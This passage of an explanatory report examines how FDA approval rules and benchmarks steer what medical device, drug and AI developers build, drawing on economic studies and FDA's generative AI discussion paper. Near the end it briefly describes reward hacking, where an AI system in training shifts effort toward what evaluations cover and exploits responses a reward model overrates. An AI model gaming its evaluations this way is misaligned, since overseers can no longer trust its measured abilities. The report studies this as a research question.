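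Rogers compared the affected device types with three groups of other devices. The first had similar numbers of patents and products beforehand, the second treated similar conditions, and the third moved to a lighter class later than the affected types did. Rogers counted patents by searching their texts for keywords from FDA's descriptions of each device type. The table gives yearly averages for each device type and uses the first comparison group, which Rogers prefers. Each change is measured relative to that group, so a fall can be larger than the starting figure if the group's own figure rose.

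| | Class III to class II | Class II to class I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | 8.3 before, 11.6 more after | 16.5 before, 10.4 more after (could be chance) |
| New products submitted to FDA | 0.95 before, 3.0 more after | No data, since most need no submission |
| New firms filing patents | 3.9 before, 6.4 more after | 7.5 before, 5.4 more after |
| Price of procedures using the device | No clear change | About 27% lower |
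| Reports of patients hospitalized | 0.25 before, 3.0 more after | 0.14 before, 1.8 fewer after |

The move from class III to class II more than doubled patents and roughly quadrupled new products. Measured against the other two comparison groups, patents rose by nearly 300%. The later patents received two to three times as many citations. A firm with no earlier FDA submission entered one of these device types about once every 14 years before the change and about once every two years afterwards.

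Product submissions jumped as soon as the lighter rules took effect, while patents rose gradually over several years. The jump came partly from products that were finished but unreleased or already on sale in Europe, so it shows only that a rule can keep existing products out of the US market, much as Harrison.ai describes. Patents are better evidence that lighter rules led to new development, because a company can't patent an old invention again.

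### Prices and safety after the change

The price results are weaker. Rogers reports that prices fell 32% after devices moved to class I, but that estimate is on a logarithmic scale and equals a fall of about 27%. It covers only 15 device types, which a language model linked to medical procedures. When human experts made the links, the fall was about 13%. For moves from class III to class II, only three device types had usable price data. Rogers's February 2023 draft, which used claims from one university hospital system, reported that prices fell 40% after these moves. The November 2023 draft and the latest version found no measurable effect.

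After device types moved to class II, reported hospitalizations rose in all three comparisons, and the rise was statistically significant against the preferred group. Rogers's conclusion that serious harm did not increase is therefore stronger than the data support. Many more people were probably using the devices by then, so each use may have been no more dangerous, but too few of these device types could be linked to procedures to check this.

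Safety improved after products moved from class II to class I. Rogers attributes this to lawsuits. At the time, manufacturers that followed class II requirements had some protection in court, which they lost when their products moved to class I. Large firms, which can't escape a big claim through bankruptcy, reduced serious events more than small ones did. In a later round of changes in 2015, manufacturers had no such protection to lose, and safety did not improve.

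### More devices of the same type

Rogers measures how much companies develop within each type of device. If FDA made stroke alerts cheaper to clear and companies responded by developing ten more, this method would record a large increase in innovation, even though crowding had worsened. A shift from narrow tasks to broad ones would not show up, because FDA defines each device type by what the device is for.

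Rogers sorted the patents by topic and found that patents on catheter delivery and polymer coatings grew rapidly after moves to class II. After moves to class I, patents on connectors and other parts grew fastest, which may have made the devices cheaper to produce. Companies were therefore working on different problems under the new rules, but still for the same kinds of device.

If a rule change steers developers toward one kind of work, they must also leave another. Rogers looked for changes in similar device types whose rules stayed the same and found none. Either the extra work was new, or developers came from so many areas that no single device type lost a noticeable number. In the two-firm example of competition and approval, by contrast, the number of developers is fixed, so a rule change can only move them from one task to another.

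The rules affected who developed devices. Firms with the least experience of FDA review increased their submissions by about 850% after devices moved to class II, compared with about 50% for the most experienced firms. The inexperienced firms started from a lower base, which inflates their percentage, but the difference still supports the complaint that approval costs burden newcomers most.

With only 12 changes from class III to class II, a few unusual device types could strongly influence the results. FDA also chose devices that it already understood well. The increase in patents is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the agency relaxed its rules for a kind of product that doctors had just begun to use.

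### The cost of going first

Moving a device to a less regulated class helps every company that makes it, but approval can be harder on the first company to submit a new kind of device. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that pioneers of high-risk devices spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in review than the companies that followed them.

The fuller account in Stern (2014), *Essays in the Economics of Health Care and the Regulation of Medical Technology*, uses records of 847 approved class III devices in 249 product codes, all submitted between 1977 and 2007. Stern compared review times for the first device in each code (the pioneer) and the first one submitted after its approval. The pioneer's review took longer, and a difference in regulatory route does not explain the gap because both devices had to go through premarket approval. Review times did not keep falling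 among later devices.

Drugs followed the opposite pattern. Among 693 new drugs, each later place in the queue for a disease group was associated with a review about 2% longer. FDA had regulated drugs for far longer than devices, and the contents of a drug application were well defined, whereas the evidence for a device could take many forms. So an approval regime does not have to penalize pioneers, although FDA's did for devices.

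Stern tested whether reviews take longer because reviewers need time to understand a new technology, using cases in which FDA gave a familiar device a new product code. The agency approved its first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984. From 1997 it put some later models under new codes because of design changes such as a second electrode. FDA had been reviewing defibrillators for over a decade by then, yet the first device in each new code still took longer to review. Across heart devices generally, the novelty of the technology did not help explain review times once Stern accounted for new product codes.

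Stern concludes that delays came mainly from uncertainty about what an application should contain and how FDA would judge it. Another test of this explanation comes from nine types of device that already had several approvals, for which FDA published guidance on what it would look for. Later reviews were about 40% (6.1 months) shorter. One of the nine was stents that release a drug to keep an artery open. FDA received the first application for such a stent in 2002 and published its guidance in 2008, after it had approved four. According to FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices*, later reviews were about 6.6 months shorter for these stents and 2.8 months shorter for heart valves.

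Reviewers might have become faster even without guidance, because they had gained experience by the time FDA wrote it. But review times generally did not keep falling after the first device in a code, so experience is unlikely to explain the whole change. The sample is small, at nine device types, and FDA chose when to write guidance for each.

A delay affects what gets developed only if companies consider it when choosing projects. Stern estimated the cost of the delay at $6.7 million or more, about 7% of the cost of bringing a high-risk device to market. Among firms making heart devices, pioneers were 25% to 52% less likely than followers to be short of money. This fits the idea that small firms avoid going first because of review. They may also avoid it because inventing a new kind of device and persuading hospitals to buy it costs more than copying one.

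FDAnews reports a comparison with drugs, where pioneers had no such delay. Small companies made up 36.4% to 54.5% of drug pioneers and 6.9% to 17.2% of device pioneers. The difference fits Stern's explanation, but the two industries differ in many other ways.

Stern's records contain only approved devices, so they can't show which projects companies abandoned or never started. The study measures how much time pioneers lost and which kinds of firms went first. It supports the claim that an existing product code makes a task more attractive, but it doesn't show how often companies gave up a harder task for that reason.

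### What longer testing buys

Longer tests can be worthwhile even if they keep some products off the market. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* (Grennan and Town, 2020) studied this trade-off for coronary stents, using monthly records of prices and use at US and European hospitals from 2004 to 2013. European reviewers checked only that a stent performed safely, while the FDA also required proof of effectiveness, which often meant a large randomized trial.

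On average, European doctors could choose from 39 stents and American doctors from 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in the United States ten months later. Four out of five European products never reached the United States, but they made up only 23% of the stents that European doctors used. Counting available products can therefore exaggerate what patients in the stricter market are missing, and the counts of pathology and eye-screening software may have the same problem.

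In return, doctors got much better information. Researchers had published a trial for 85% of the FDA-approved stents and 20% of those sold only in Europe. Trials averaged 1,313 patients for the first group and 280 for the second. European doctors benefited from the American trials too. When a stent was in a US trial, its use in Europe increased and became steadier over time. Stents outside US trials showed neither change, even though doctors were using them every day. Grennan and Town infer that doctors learned almost nothing about a stent's quality from ordinary use, because nobody systematically linked the stents to patient outcomes.

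They then built a model to estimate how much testing would be best, weighing what doctors learn from a trial against the delay and expense. The best trials were 16 to 17 months longer than Europe required, and US practice was statistically indistinguishable from this optimum. Leaving aside what Europe learns from US trials, the extra testing raised the total benefit to patients and manufacturers by 3.9% to 6.3% compared with Europe's rule.

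In the model, with 12 extra months of trials, 76 new stents would enter over ten years if every manufacturer went ahead, but 32 would enter if manufacturers dropped each stent whose expected profit was below the cost of its trial. Weaker stents would tend to be dropped first. When trials cost five times as much as assumed and manufacturers could drop out, the model no longer supported extra testing.

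Grennan and Town take the stents that companies had invented as given and ask which of them would be sold. If a strict rule had led companies to design different stents or leave the field, their model would not capture that change. Their results cover the value of evidence and the number of products on the market, but not how much companies develop or which tasks they choose.

### Trial length and the choice of cancer research

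The best evidence about the choice of tasks comes from drug development. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) compared research on cancers at different stages. Companies have often had to show that a cancer drug helps patients live longer. This may take more than a decade for early cancers but is fairly quick for advanced ones, because many of those patients die within a few years.

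Waiting is especially expensive because a company usually applies for a patent before its trials, and the patent's term runs from the application. Each extra year of testing leaves the company one less year to sell the drug without competition. Investors may also dislike waiting for reasons unrelated to patents.

Using a registry of cancer trials and US survival records, Budish and colleagues found about 12,000 trials for patients whose cancer had spread to distant parts of the body, roughly 10% of whom survive five years. They found about 6,000 trials for patients whose cancer had not spread, roughly 70% of whom survive that long. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer.

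After allowing for differences in the number of patients, Budish and colleagues found that the tendency to do less research where patients live longer largely disappeared in blood cancers such as leukemia. Regulators had long accepted blood measurements as a surrogate for survival in these cancers, so a trial could be short even if patients lived for many years. If companies avoided early cancers for purely commercial reasons, they should have avoided the slower blood cancers too. The pattern is also hard to explain by scientific difficulty alone, because publicly funded trials in other cancers focused less on patients with short life expectancies than private trials did.

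This resembles the steering claim, because an accepted surrogate appears to have changed which patients companies tried to help. Budish and colleagues estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research. They assumed that the extra research would have been about as productive as the research that companies did.

The study is limited because nobody changed the rule for one group of cancers while leaving the others alone. Blood cancers may be easier to study for other reasons, such as the ease of taking repeated samples. The study supports the claim that approval rules steer development toward easily certified tasks, in this case those where proof comes faster. It doesn't test whether they steer development toward narrow tasks, because a drug for early cancer is no broader than a drug for advanced cancer.

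Medical devices face a similar problem with patents. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review, notes that until recently the claim that delays under Europe's newer device law reduce innovation rested largely on companies' own reports. It describes a 2026 economic model in which three extra years of protection for the highest-risk devices would raise development effort aimed at Europe by about 13%. An increase follows from the way patents work, but its size depends on the model's inputs.

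### Novel drugs and the money to attempt them

A company may also avoid unfamiliar work because it can't absorb the loss if it fails. In *Missing Novelty in Drug Development* (2022), Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou measured how closely the chemical structures of new drug candidates resembled those of earlier candidates. The more novel ones were less likely to win FDA approval, but their patents appeared to be more valuable. A company that chose a novel candidate over a familiar one therefore took a greater risk for a larger potential return.

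Krieger and colleagues used the start of Medicare's prescription drug coverage in 2006 to study what held companies back. The coverage brought more money to companies that already sold many drugs to older people and still had years of patent protection left. Those companies then developed more novel drug candidates than others. Both groups faced the same FDA standards, so money alone was enough to change what companies tried to develop.

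This complicates the view that approval rules lead companies to develop familiar products. The risk of rejection may discourage novelty, but it discourages rich companies less than poor ones. Some of that risk comes from the drugs themselves, because a new type of molecule is more likely to fail in patients. Chemical novelty is also only loosely related to the choice of task (here, which disease to treat), since an unusual molecule can treat a disease that already has ten drugs and a familiar one can help with a neglected disease.

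### Germany's directory of health apps

Germany provides a rare public record of medical software approved under a different evidence rule. Since 2020, German doctors have been able to prescribe apps from a directory run by the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices, and public health insurance pays for them. To keep an app in the directory, its manufacturer must show in a comparative study that the app improves patients' health or makes it easier for them to manage their care. An app can enter provisionally while its manufacturer collects that evidence. It cannot qualify by resembling an earlier app, because the directory does not use predicates.

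The apps are concentrated in a different field from FDA's AI devices. Mental health has been the largest category, with close to half of the listings in the directory's early years. Other apps deal with problems such as back pain, obesity and tinnitus. FDA's list had no AI devices under a psychiatry panel at the end of 2025.

Most of that contrast comes from what the directory admits. It is for apps that patients use themselves, so a program that only helps a radiologist read scans can't be listed, however good its evidence. The directory began with devices in the lower risk classes, and many of its apps don't use AI. Payment matters too, because a listing gives an app access to tens of millions of insured people. Comparing the two lists can't separate the effect of the evidence rule from the effects of these other conditions.

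The directory's concentration in mental health is more informative. Requiring evidence of benefit to patients did not spread developers evenly across medicine, and they may have preferred mental health partly because convincing evidence is easy to produce there. A company with an app for depression, anxiety or insomnia can recruit people online, give half of them the app and ask everyone to fill in a symptom questionnaire a few months later. An app meant to prevent heart attacks would need a much longer and larger study. Developers also had other reasons to choose mental health, including long waits for psychotherapy and the ease of turning some kinds of therapy into written exercises.

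### How far the results apply to software

Rogers found the largest effects when devices moved out of class III. Most AI devices are already in class II, so those effects are a poor guide to what further relaxation would do. The cost difference was large for the devices that moved. Rogers cites a survey that put the average cost of premarket approval at $75 million and of 510(k) clearance at $24 million. A developer that can test its program on stored scans spends far less, so a looser rule would save it less.

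Harrison.ai's proposed exemption was closer to the moves from class II to class I, because it would have removed review before sale. Those moves brought in new firms, but the overall rise in patents might have been chance. The improvement in safety is also a weak argument for exempting software, because it depended on manufacturers losing a legal defense and on injured patients being able to trace their injuries to the device. A patient whose cancer goes unnoticed on a scan may never learn that a program missed it too.

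Stern's explanation for delay should apply to AI software better than the 7.2-month figure does. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745 on Software* repeats the 34% figure when discussing medical software in Europe, but it comes from high-risk American devices, many of them implants. New kinds of AI software usually take the De Novo route, which *Beyond the 510(k)* (Aboy, Crespo and Stern, 2024) describes as less burdensome than what novel devices would have faced in the past. The De Novo route helps followers even more, because the special controls specify what to test, much as guidance did in Stern's study. Going first could therefore be a bigger disadvantage for software than it was for stents, even if the review is shorter.

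The stent results apply only partly to software. In Grennan and Town's model, testing is worth more when products vary more in quality, and the three brain-bleed detectors tested in Stockholm varied a great deal. But those programs were run on the same stored scans, without months of recruiting patients. When a useful test is that quick, the regulator can ask for more evidence with less delay than a stent trial causes. Finding out whether patients recover better with the software would still take time.

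The cancer study is the closest match to an AI developer's choice between building software that sends an alert and software that predicts a disease. Proving that a prediction works takes longer, although old patient records can sometimes shorten the wait. Patents may also matter less for software than for drugs. If so, the wait would discourage AI developers mainly where no such records exist, or where the software changes the treatment and old records can't show how much patients would have benefited.

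## What happens to broad medical AI under current rules

The devices and drugs in those studies each had one main purpose. Some medical AI developers now start from a foundation model, which they can adapt to many uses. If US approval rules favor narrow tasks, we would expect these developers to split their models into smaller products, bring them to market late, or sell them where they need no approval. There were examples of each in 2026, although the rules aren't always the most likely cause.

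### Four categories from one model

In September 2026 DeepHealth received 510(k) clearance for Chest XRay, a detection program built on a foundation model that the company had trained on large numbers of chest X-rays. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), the program detects and marks the location of four categories of finding:

- nodules, which are small spots in the lung
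- consolidation, where fluid or other material has replaced the air in part of the lung
- abnormalities in the middle of the chest or where the airways and blood vessels enter the lungs
- abnormalities in the space around the lungs, such as the trapped air that can make a lung collapse

A chest X-ray foundation model can learn visual patterns that would support many outputs. To turn it into a product, a developer chooses which outputs radiologists will see, writes a stated use that covers them, and tests the finished software for that use. FDA authorizes that product rather than the underlying model, so anything else the model can recognize stays out of the US version until the company obtains another authorization. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) quotes a DeepHealth executive who called the result "a precise, FDA-cleared clinical capability".

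US products can now report more than they used to. Each of DeepHealth's categories can include several conditions, and the software shows where the problem is, which the US versions of Annalise.ai's and Lunit's programs could not do in the 2024 comparison. DeepHealth uses the same model in Europe, where the company says it analyzes more than 2.8 million examinations a year, so it didn't build a smaller model for FDA, though it may have restricted what the US product can report.

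DeepHealth says the foundation model will speed up work on further findings. This could make approval rules matter more. If adding a finding becomes easier but proving that it works doesn't, developers will have more reason to choose the findings that are simplest to test.

UpDoc, which makes software that follows up with patients between doctor's visits, put similar limits on a language model. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) says FDA cleared the product in December 2025 and describes it as a fixed protocol with a conversational interface. But in September 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees FDA, told MedTech Dive that the agency had not authorized any generative AI device. Both statements could be true if the department doesn't count a product as generative when a fixed protocol handles the medical part.

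### Software that drafts radiology reports

A radiology report is harder to divide into parts. It can describe any abnormality, compare the scan with earlier ones, or note that nothing is wrong, so software that drafts these reports has no fixed list of outputs.

In 2026, the FDA granted Breakthrough designation to two companies' software for drafting radiology reports. Aidoc's First Read analyzes chest X-rays and writes preliminary report text (*FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, Imaging Technology News, 2026). Harrison.ai's product, designated in November, also uses the patient's history, earlier images and earlier reports. A radiologist reviews and edits each draft before approving it.

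FDA grants Breakthrough designation to devices that could improve the treatment or diagnosis of life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating conditions. The designation gives the company closer contact with FDA and priority in review, but the company must still apply for authorization through one of the usual routes and supply the evidence. Harrison.ai's press release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), states that the product is for investigational use only and that only 16% of Breakthrough devices have ever received authorization. The remaining 84% is not a failure rate, because many of those devices are still in development. Harrison.ai has obtained clearance for two of its four designated products.

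In a pilot study by Harrison.ai, radiologists finished reports 49% faster when they saw a draft from the company's software. Although the product is open-ended, the company measured its accuracy on just 14 urgent or important findings. On average, the drafts included 63% of the abnormalities that a radiologist working alone had missed. These are the company's own results, and a radiologist might not accept a correct suggestion. FDA would also need to know how often the drafts contain errors and how often radiologists leave those errors in.

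The designations show that current rules haven't stopped companies from working on broad products. But Aidoc and Harrison.ai both have years of experience with the FDA and income from narrower products. Aidoc's chief executive told MedTech Dive that guidance on generative AI would be helpful but not critical. Erez Kaminski, whose company Ketryx helps device makers with compliance, said some developers are going ahead while others wait, depending on their size and how much risk they will accept. This fits what Rogers and Stern found about small and inexperienced firms.

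FDA's TEMPO pilot lets a few companies reach patients before authorization by exempting them from premarket requirements while they collect data from ordinary use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioral therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent, and these conversations have even less of a fixed output than a radiology report.

### Choosing whether to be regulated

Many developers never apply to the FDA. Stern (2022) argues in *The Regulation of Medical AI* that approval rules affect both whether a company makes a regulated product and which one it makes. Because US law defines a medical device largely by its intended use, a company that avoids medical claims can sometimes reach the market sooner and at lower cost.

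Other companies want to be regulated. Insurers may be more willing to pay for an authorized product, and doctors more willing to recommend it. Stern's example is "prescription digital therapeutics", a label that software companies invented for treatment apps, hoping that insurers would cover products that doctors prescribe. Some developers of genetic tests for tumors also sought FDA review voluntarily, partly to help win insurance coverage. These companies see approval as a way to sell their products, so it doesn't only drive developers away.

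Hospitals and insurers have their own reasons to build unregulated AI. Stern cites research by Price, Sachs and Eisenberg, who expected these organizations to develop tools for improving quality or managing scarce facilities, because they already hold the data and would benefit most from using it.

Since 2016, US law has excluded some software that helps clinicians make decisions from the definition of a device if the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendation. A program that suggests a drug dose and shows its reasoning may qualify, but one that analyzes a medical image cannot, no matter how clearly its reasoning is shown. This must account for some of radiology's lead on FDA's list, because developers in other specialties can build decision tools that use text and laboratory results and never appear on the list.

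The scope of the exclusion also changes over time. Stern wrote in December 2022 that recent guidance had significantly narrowed it, and in January 2026 FDA published new guidance that widened it. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), FDA still considers whether the software supports a professional's judgment or replaces it, and whether the professional can check the reasoning. FDA has also relaxed its rules on wellness products. A sensor that estimates blood pressure without piercing the skin can now avoid review if its maker sells it for wellness. Dexcom had already used the wellness category in 2024, when it added a generative AI feature that gives personalized advice to users of its over-the-counter glucose sensors. Dexcom said the feature needed no submission to FDA.

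General chatbots are the broadest systems outside FDA's reach. They can discuss symptoms, drugs and test results, but their makers sell them as general-purpose products. At an FDA advisory meeting in 2025, the researcher William Agnew cited a study in which nearly a quarter of large language model users said they had used one for mental health, and he said that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. Anyone can discuss depression with a general chatbot that no regulator has reviewed for that use, whereas Limbic needed a place in a pilot to offer therapy by phone.

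### Whether regulation diverts useful work

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *AI and Health Care* that these exemptions lead developers away from the work that would help patients most. It says companies that make a medical claim face long delays and millions of dollars in costs, so they instead build tools for administration, data collection and limited analysis.

Cato's own figures weaken the argument about cost. Cato estimates that the most basic software 510(k) costs a few hundred thousand dollars in total, and that only complex class III devices that need clinical trials cost tens of millions. Most AI devices go through 510(k). A few hundred thousand dollars could deter a small start-up but seems unlikely to deter a large AI company.

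Cato's main example is OpenAI's ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records and wellness apps to the chatbot. Cato says OpenAI designed it to fit the wellness exemption and gave up the chance to offer doctors a quick check on their work. Cato doesn't show that OpenAI would have offered that check under other rules. Delay is a more plausible obstacle than fees for a company of OpenAI's size, because a review can take up to a year and developers release new models every few months.

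Cato also says that developers hesitate to improve general chatbots for medical use because the FDA might treat the improvement as a sign of medical intent. If so, the rules would clearly be steering developers away from improving chatbots that people already use for medical advice, but Cato gives no example of a company that held back an improvement for this reason.

Symptom checkers only partly fit the argument. Programs such as Ada and Buoy ask about a person's symptoms and return a ranked list of possible conditions. Cato says they meet FDA's definition of a device, but FDA has chosen not to enforce its requirements for them. As Cato would predict, companies built products where they faced no review. But suggesting a diagnosis isn't administrative work, so in this case the lack of review didn't lead developers away from medicine's harder problems. Developers also didn't have to prove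 to FDA that their products worked.

The best support for Cato comes from Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, who told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". She said companies are concentrating on administrative tools until FDA explains what evidence it wants, and "no one really wants to be the guinea pig." This is only one lawyer's impression, but her explanation can be tested. If uncertainty is holding these companies back, they should move into clinical products once FDA publishes clear requirements, even strict ones.

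Some developers may stay with administrative tools because they can be good business. When software writes up a doctor's conversation with a patient, the doctor can check the note right after the visit, and the hospital can measure how much time the software saves. The hospital doesn't have to wait months to see whether patients recover, or persuade an insurer to cover a new treatment. Buyers can therefore easily certify note-taking themselves, whatever FDA does. Stern notes that administrative tools rarely count as medical devices, so easy sales and light regulation favor the same products, and we can't tell from their popularity which one attracted developers.

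### FDA's plan for testing open-ended answers

On August 18, 2026, FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until October 19. The agency said that the paper was neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy, and that it didn't address whether FDA already had the legal power to do what the paper described.

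FDA usually asks developers to test software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. For generative AI, that range "may be too large for such testing to be practical", according to a passage quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026). FDA is considering assessing generative AI more like doctors, who take exams and then work under supervision without first being tested on every possible case.

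The amount of testing would depend on how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong answer could do. Independence ranges from giving information, through directing someone to act, to acting with or without a clinician's supervision. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives two of FDA's examples. Software that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would carry less risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with similar supervision. FDA might consider advice just as directive when it ends with "talk to your doctor".

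The exam stage would consist of benchmarks, which are reusable tests with set questions and scoring. Innolitics lists ten abilities, in four groups, that the FDA might test.

| Group | What the tests would cover | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognizing emergencies, staying within the stated use, admitting uncertainty | Sounding certain about a disputed question |
| Clinical skill | Medical knowledge, gathering information, calculation, communication | Settling on a diagnosis too early |
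| Consistency | Repeated and reworded questions, different groups of patients | Changing the advice when a patient rephrases the question |
| Acting independently | Planning steps and using other software | Taking an irreversible step without asking a person |

Refusing too many reasonable questions would also count as a failure, and so would sending every patient to the emergency department. Developers would test the finished product as well as the underlying model.

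Benchmarks can't show how a product performs with real patients, so a second stage would check this. A developer might run the software on old cases, or run it during live care with its answers hidden from staff. The developer could also have trained actors pose as patients, ask clinicians to judge the software's answers to real cases, or run a prospective study. The choice would depend on the product's use and risk, and FDA doesn't expect every product to need a prospective study.

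Many medical questions have no single correct answer, so the FDA must decide what counts as good enough. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports two possible standards: the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians and the performance of a median clinician. The second could allow a product that gives worse advice than many of the doctors who use it, which would be harmful if those doctors deferred to it.

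FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the manufacturer monitored it closely afterwards. The manufacturer might repeat the benchmarks, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. Monitoring would matter most when another company supplies the underlying model and can change it.

Testing general abilities could make broad products cheaper to certify than requiring separate evidence for each finding, as a company with a 124-finding product would want. But a good overall score can hide poor performance on particular diseases, just as an average across findings can. The plan also leaves developers a reason to stay narrow. FDA would choose tests to fit a product's use and risk, so software that only gives low-stakes information would need the least evidence. That may sensibly protect patients, but it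 would still make such software cheaper to certify than a system that treats people.

### The response to the plan

FDA received more than 500 comments (RAPS, *GenAI*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports judging risk by independence and consequences, but asks FDA to exclude software that the law doesn't define as a device (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). Groups representing health care providers want developers to be responsible for safety and performance (Vaidya, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, 2026). Innolitics, which sells regulatory services to device makers, strongly favors moving the burden of evidence from before sale to after, because pre-sale studies can bankrupt a company with no income yet.

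Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the plan is as new as it sounds. She writes that the benchmarks and clinical checks are mostly familiar device tests under other names, and that FDA doesn't explain how a developer should set a passing standard for a product whose answers vary. FDA has said before that evidence gathered after sale could fill gaps, but in her experience it has been reluctant to accept that evidence in place of evidence gathered before sale.

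The plan doesn't resolve the uncertainty that Levy Friedman described either. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the plan leaves open which generative products are devices, how much evidence each level of risk would require, and how those levels correspond to FDA's three classes. Formal policy could be months or years away. After FDA's first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, the main guidance took years, and individual authorizations set the pattern in the meantime. For example, FDA authorized the first predetermined change control plans in 2020. The first report-drafting product to win authorization may likewise establish what its rivals must prove, and could become their predicate.

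## Whether tests steer the development of general-purpose models

The FDA's plan would use benchmarks to help decide which generative products may be sold for medical use. For most other uses of a frontier model, benchmarks play no part in whether a product may be sold, and developers also face different choices.

Money a company spends on a stroke alert can't also go to a glaucoma detector, and FDA's rules affect which is cheaper to sell. A frontier developer sells one model for programming, tutoring, legal drafting and thousands of other tasks, and no regulator makes it remove untested abilities. If tests steer this developer, they do so by changing how it divides its researchers, data and computing power among those tasks.

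Researchers use test scores to decide which changes to a model's training to keep. Companies advertise their models' scores, and customers and investors use them to compare models. Google released Gemini 3 with a table of its results on nineteen benchmarks, according to *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

One complication is that training a general model in mathematics may also make it better at law, whereas training a medical imaging program to spot blocked arteries does not help it detect glaucoma. A general model can therefore improve at a task that its developer neglects.

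### A worker with two tasks

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) analyzes what happens when an employer can measure only part of a job. It starts with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, but opponents expected teachers to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

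In the model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into a measured task (t1) and an unmeasured one (t2). The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of the measured result. The worker gets some satisfaction from the job and so puts some effort into both tasks even without a bonus. The effect of the bonus depends on whether doing more of one task makes the other harder or easier for the worker.

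A small example, with invented numbers, shows the range of outcomes. Suppose the worker's personal cost is

½t1² + ½t2² + c × t1 × t2 − 4(1 + c)(t1 + t2).

The last term is the satisfaction, set so that the worker puts 4 units of effort into each task without a bonus. The interaction between the tasks is c, which is positive when they compete for the worker's attention. The employer then offers a bonus of 3 per unit on the measured task.

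| How the tasks interact | Effort on the measured task | Effort on the unmeasured task |
|---|---|---|
| They compete (c = 0.5) | 4 rises to 8 | 4 falls to 2 |
| They are independent (c = 0) | 4 rises to 7 | 4 stays at 4 |
| They help each other (c = −0.5) | 4 rises to 8 | 4 rises to 6 |

The harm disappears when the tasks are independent, and the bonus helps both tasks when they support each other. When the tasks compete, the effect depends on the size of the bonus. A bonus of 1.5 leads to efforts of 6 and 3, and a bonus of 6 leads to efforts of 12 and 0. If the job's value is the product of the two efforts, it rises from 16 without a bonus to 18 with the smaller bonus, but falls to 0 with the larger one.

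Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when a measured task and an essential unmeasured task draw on the same pool of attention, the employer should pay a fixed wage and no bonus. They use this to explain why home remodeling contracts rarely reward builders for finishing on time. Commercial construction contracts often do, because commercial buyers can better specify and monitor quality. They also propose giving the measured tasks to one worker and the unmeasured tasks to another.

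A frontier developer resembles the worker here, and customers, investors and the press resemble the employer. Tasks compete for the developer's limited staff and computing power. But effort on one task may also directly improve results on another, so the worker-employer model has to be adjusted. In the competing case above, effort on the measured task rose by 4 units and effort on the unmeasured task fell by 2. If each unit of measured effort also produces more than half a unit of progress on the unmeasured task, results on the unmeasured task still improve. Whether benchmarks harm unmeasured abilities therefore depends on how much training on measured tasks improves those abilities, which researchers can test.

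The same theory can describe an AI system in training. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) treats the system as the worker and its designer as the employer. In this model, the system shifts its effort toward whatever the designer's evaluation covers.

### Rewards that a program can check

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the choices that earned high rewards more likely. A program can grade a mathematics problem by comparing the model's final answer with a stored correct one, giving a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It can grade code by running it against a set of tests. Once someone has written the problem and its answer, each further attempt requires only computing power.

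A request for advice on a difficult conversation has no stored answer to check a response against. Developers instead ask people which of several responses they prefer, train a second model (a reward model) to predict those preferences, and use its predictions as rewards. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Where and What to Reward?* that human preferences are expensive to collect on a large scale.

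OpenAI trained o1, the first of the recent "reasoning" models, on math and coding problems with checkable answers, and developers have since extended the method to many other tasks, according to Epoch AI. Each new kind of task needs an environment, a simulated setting where a model can act and be scored. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such environments over the following year.

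For a frontier developer, the program that checks a model's answers can help create an ability and then measure it, so checkable tasks are cheaper both to train on and to report. In medical imaging, by contrast, an easy test mainly saves money at the end, when the company applies for authorization.

This makes it harder to tell whether public tests steer development. A developer would have good reason to concentrate on mathematics and code even if nobody published benchmark scores. Doing so is evidence that it favors tasks whose results are easy to check, but it could favor them entirely because of the cost of training.

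Some researchers are trying to make tasks without a single right answer easier to grade. *Writing-Zero* (2025) trains a reward model to critique two pieces of creative writing and choose between them, then uses its judgments to train the writing model. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tries to learn a reward that recognizes expert writing, because models trained without a reliable check tend to produce fluent but poor text. A learned reward is easier to exploit than a stored answer, since a model can find responses that the reward model overrates. If these methods still succeed, developers will have less reason to favor tasks with a single right answer.

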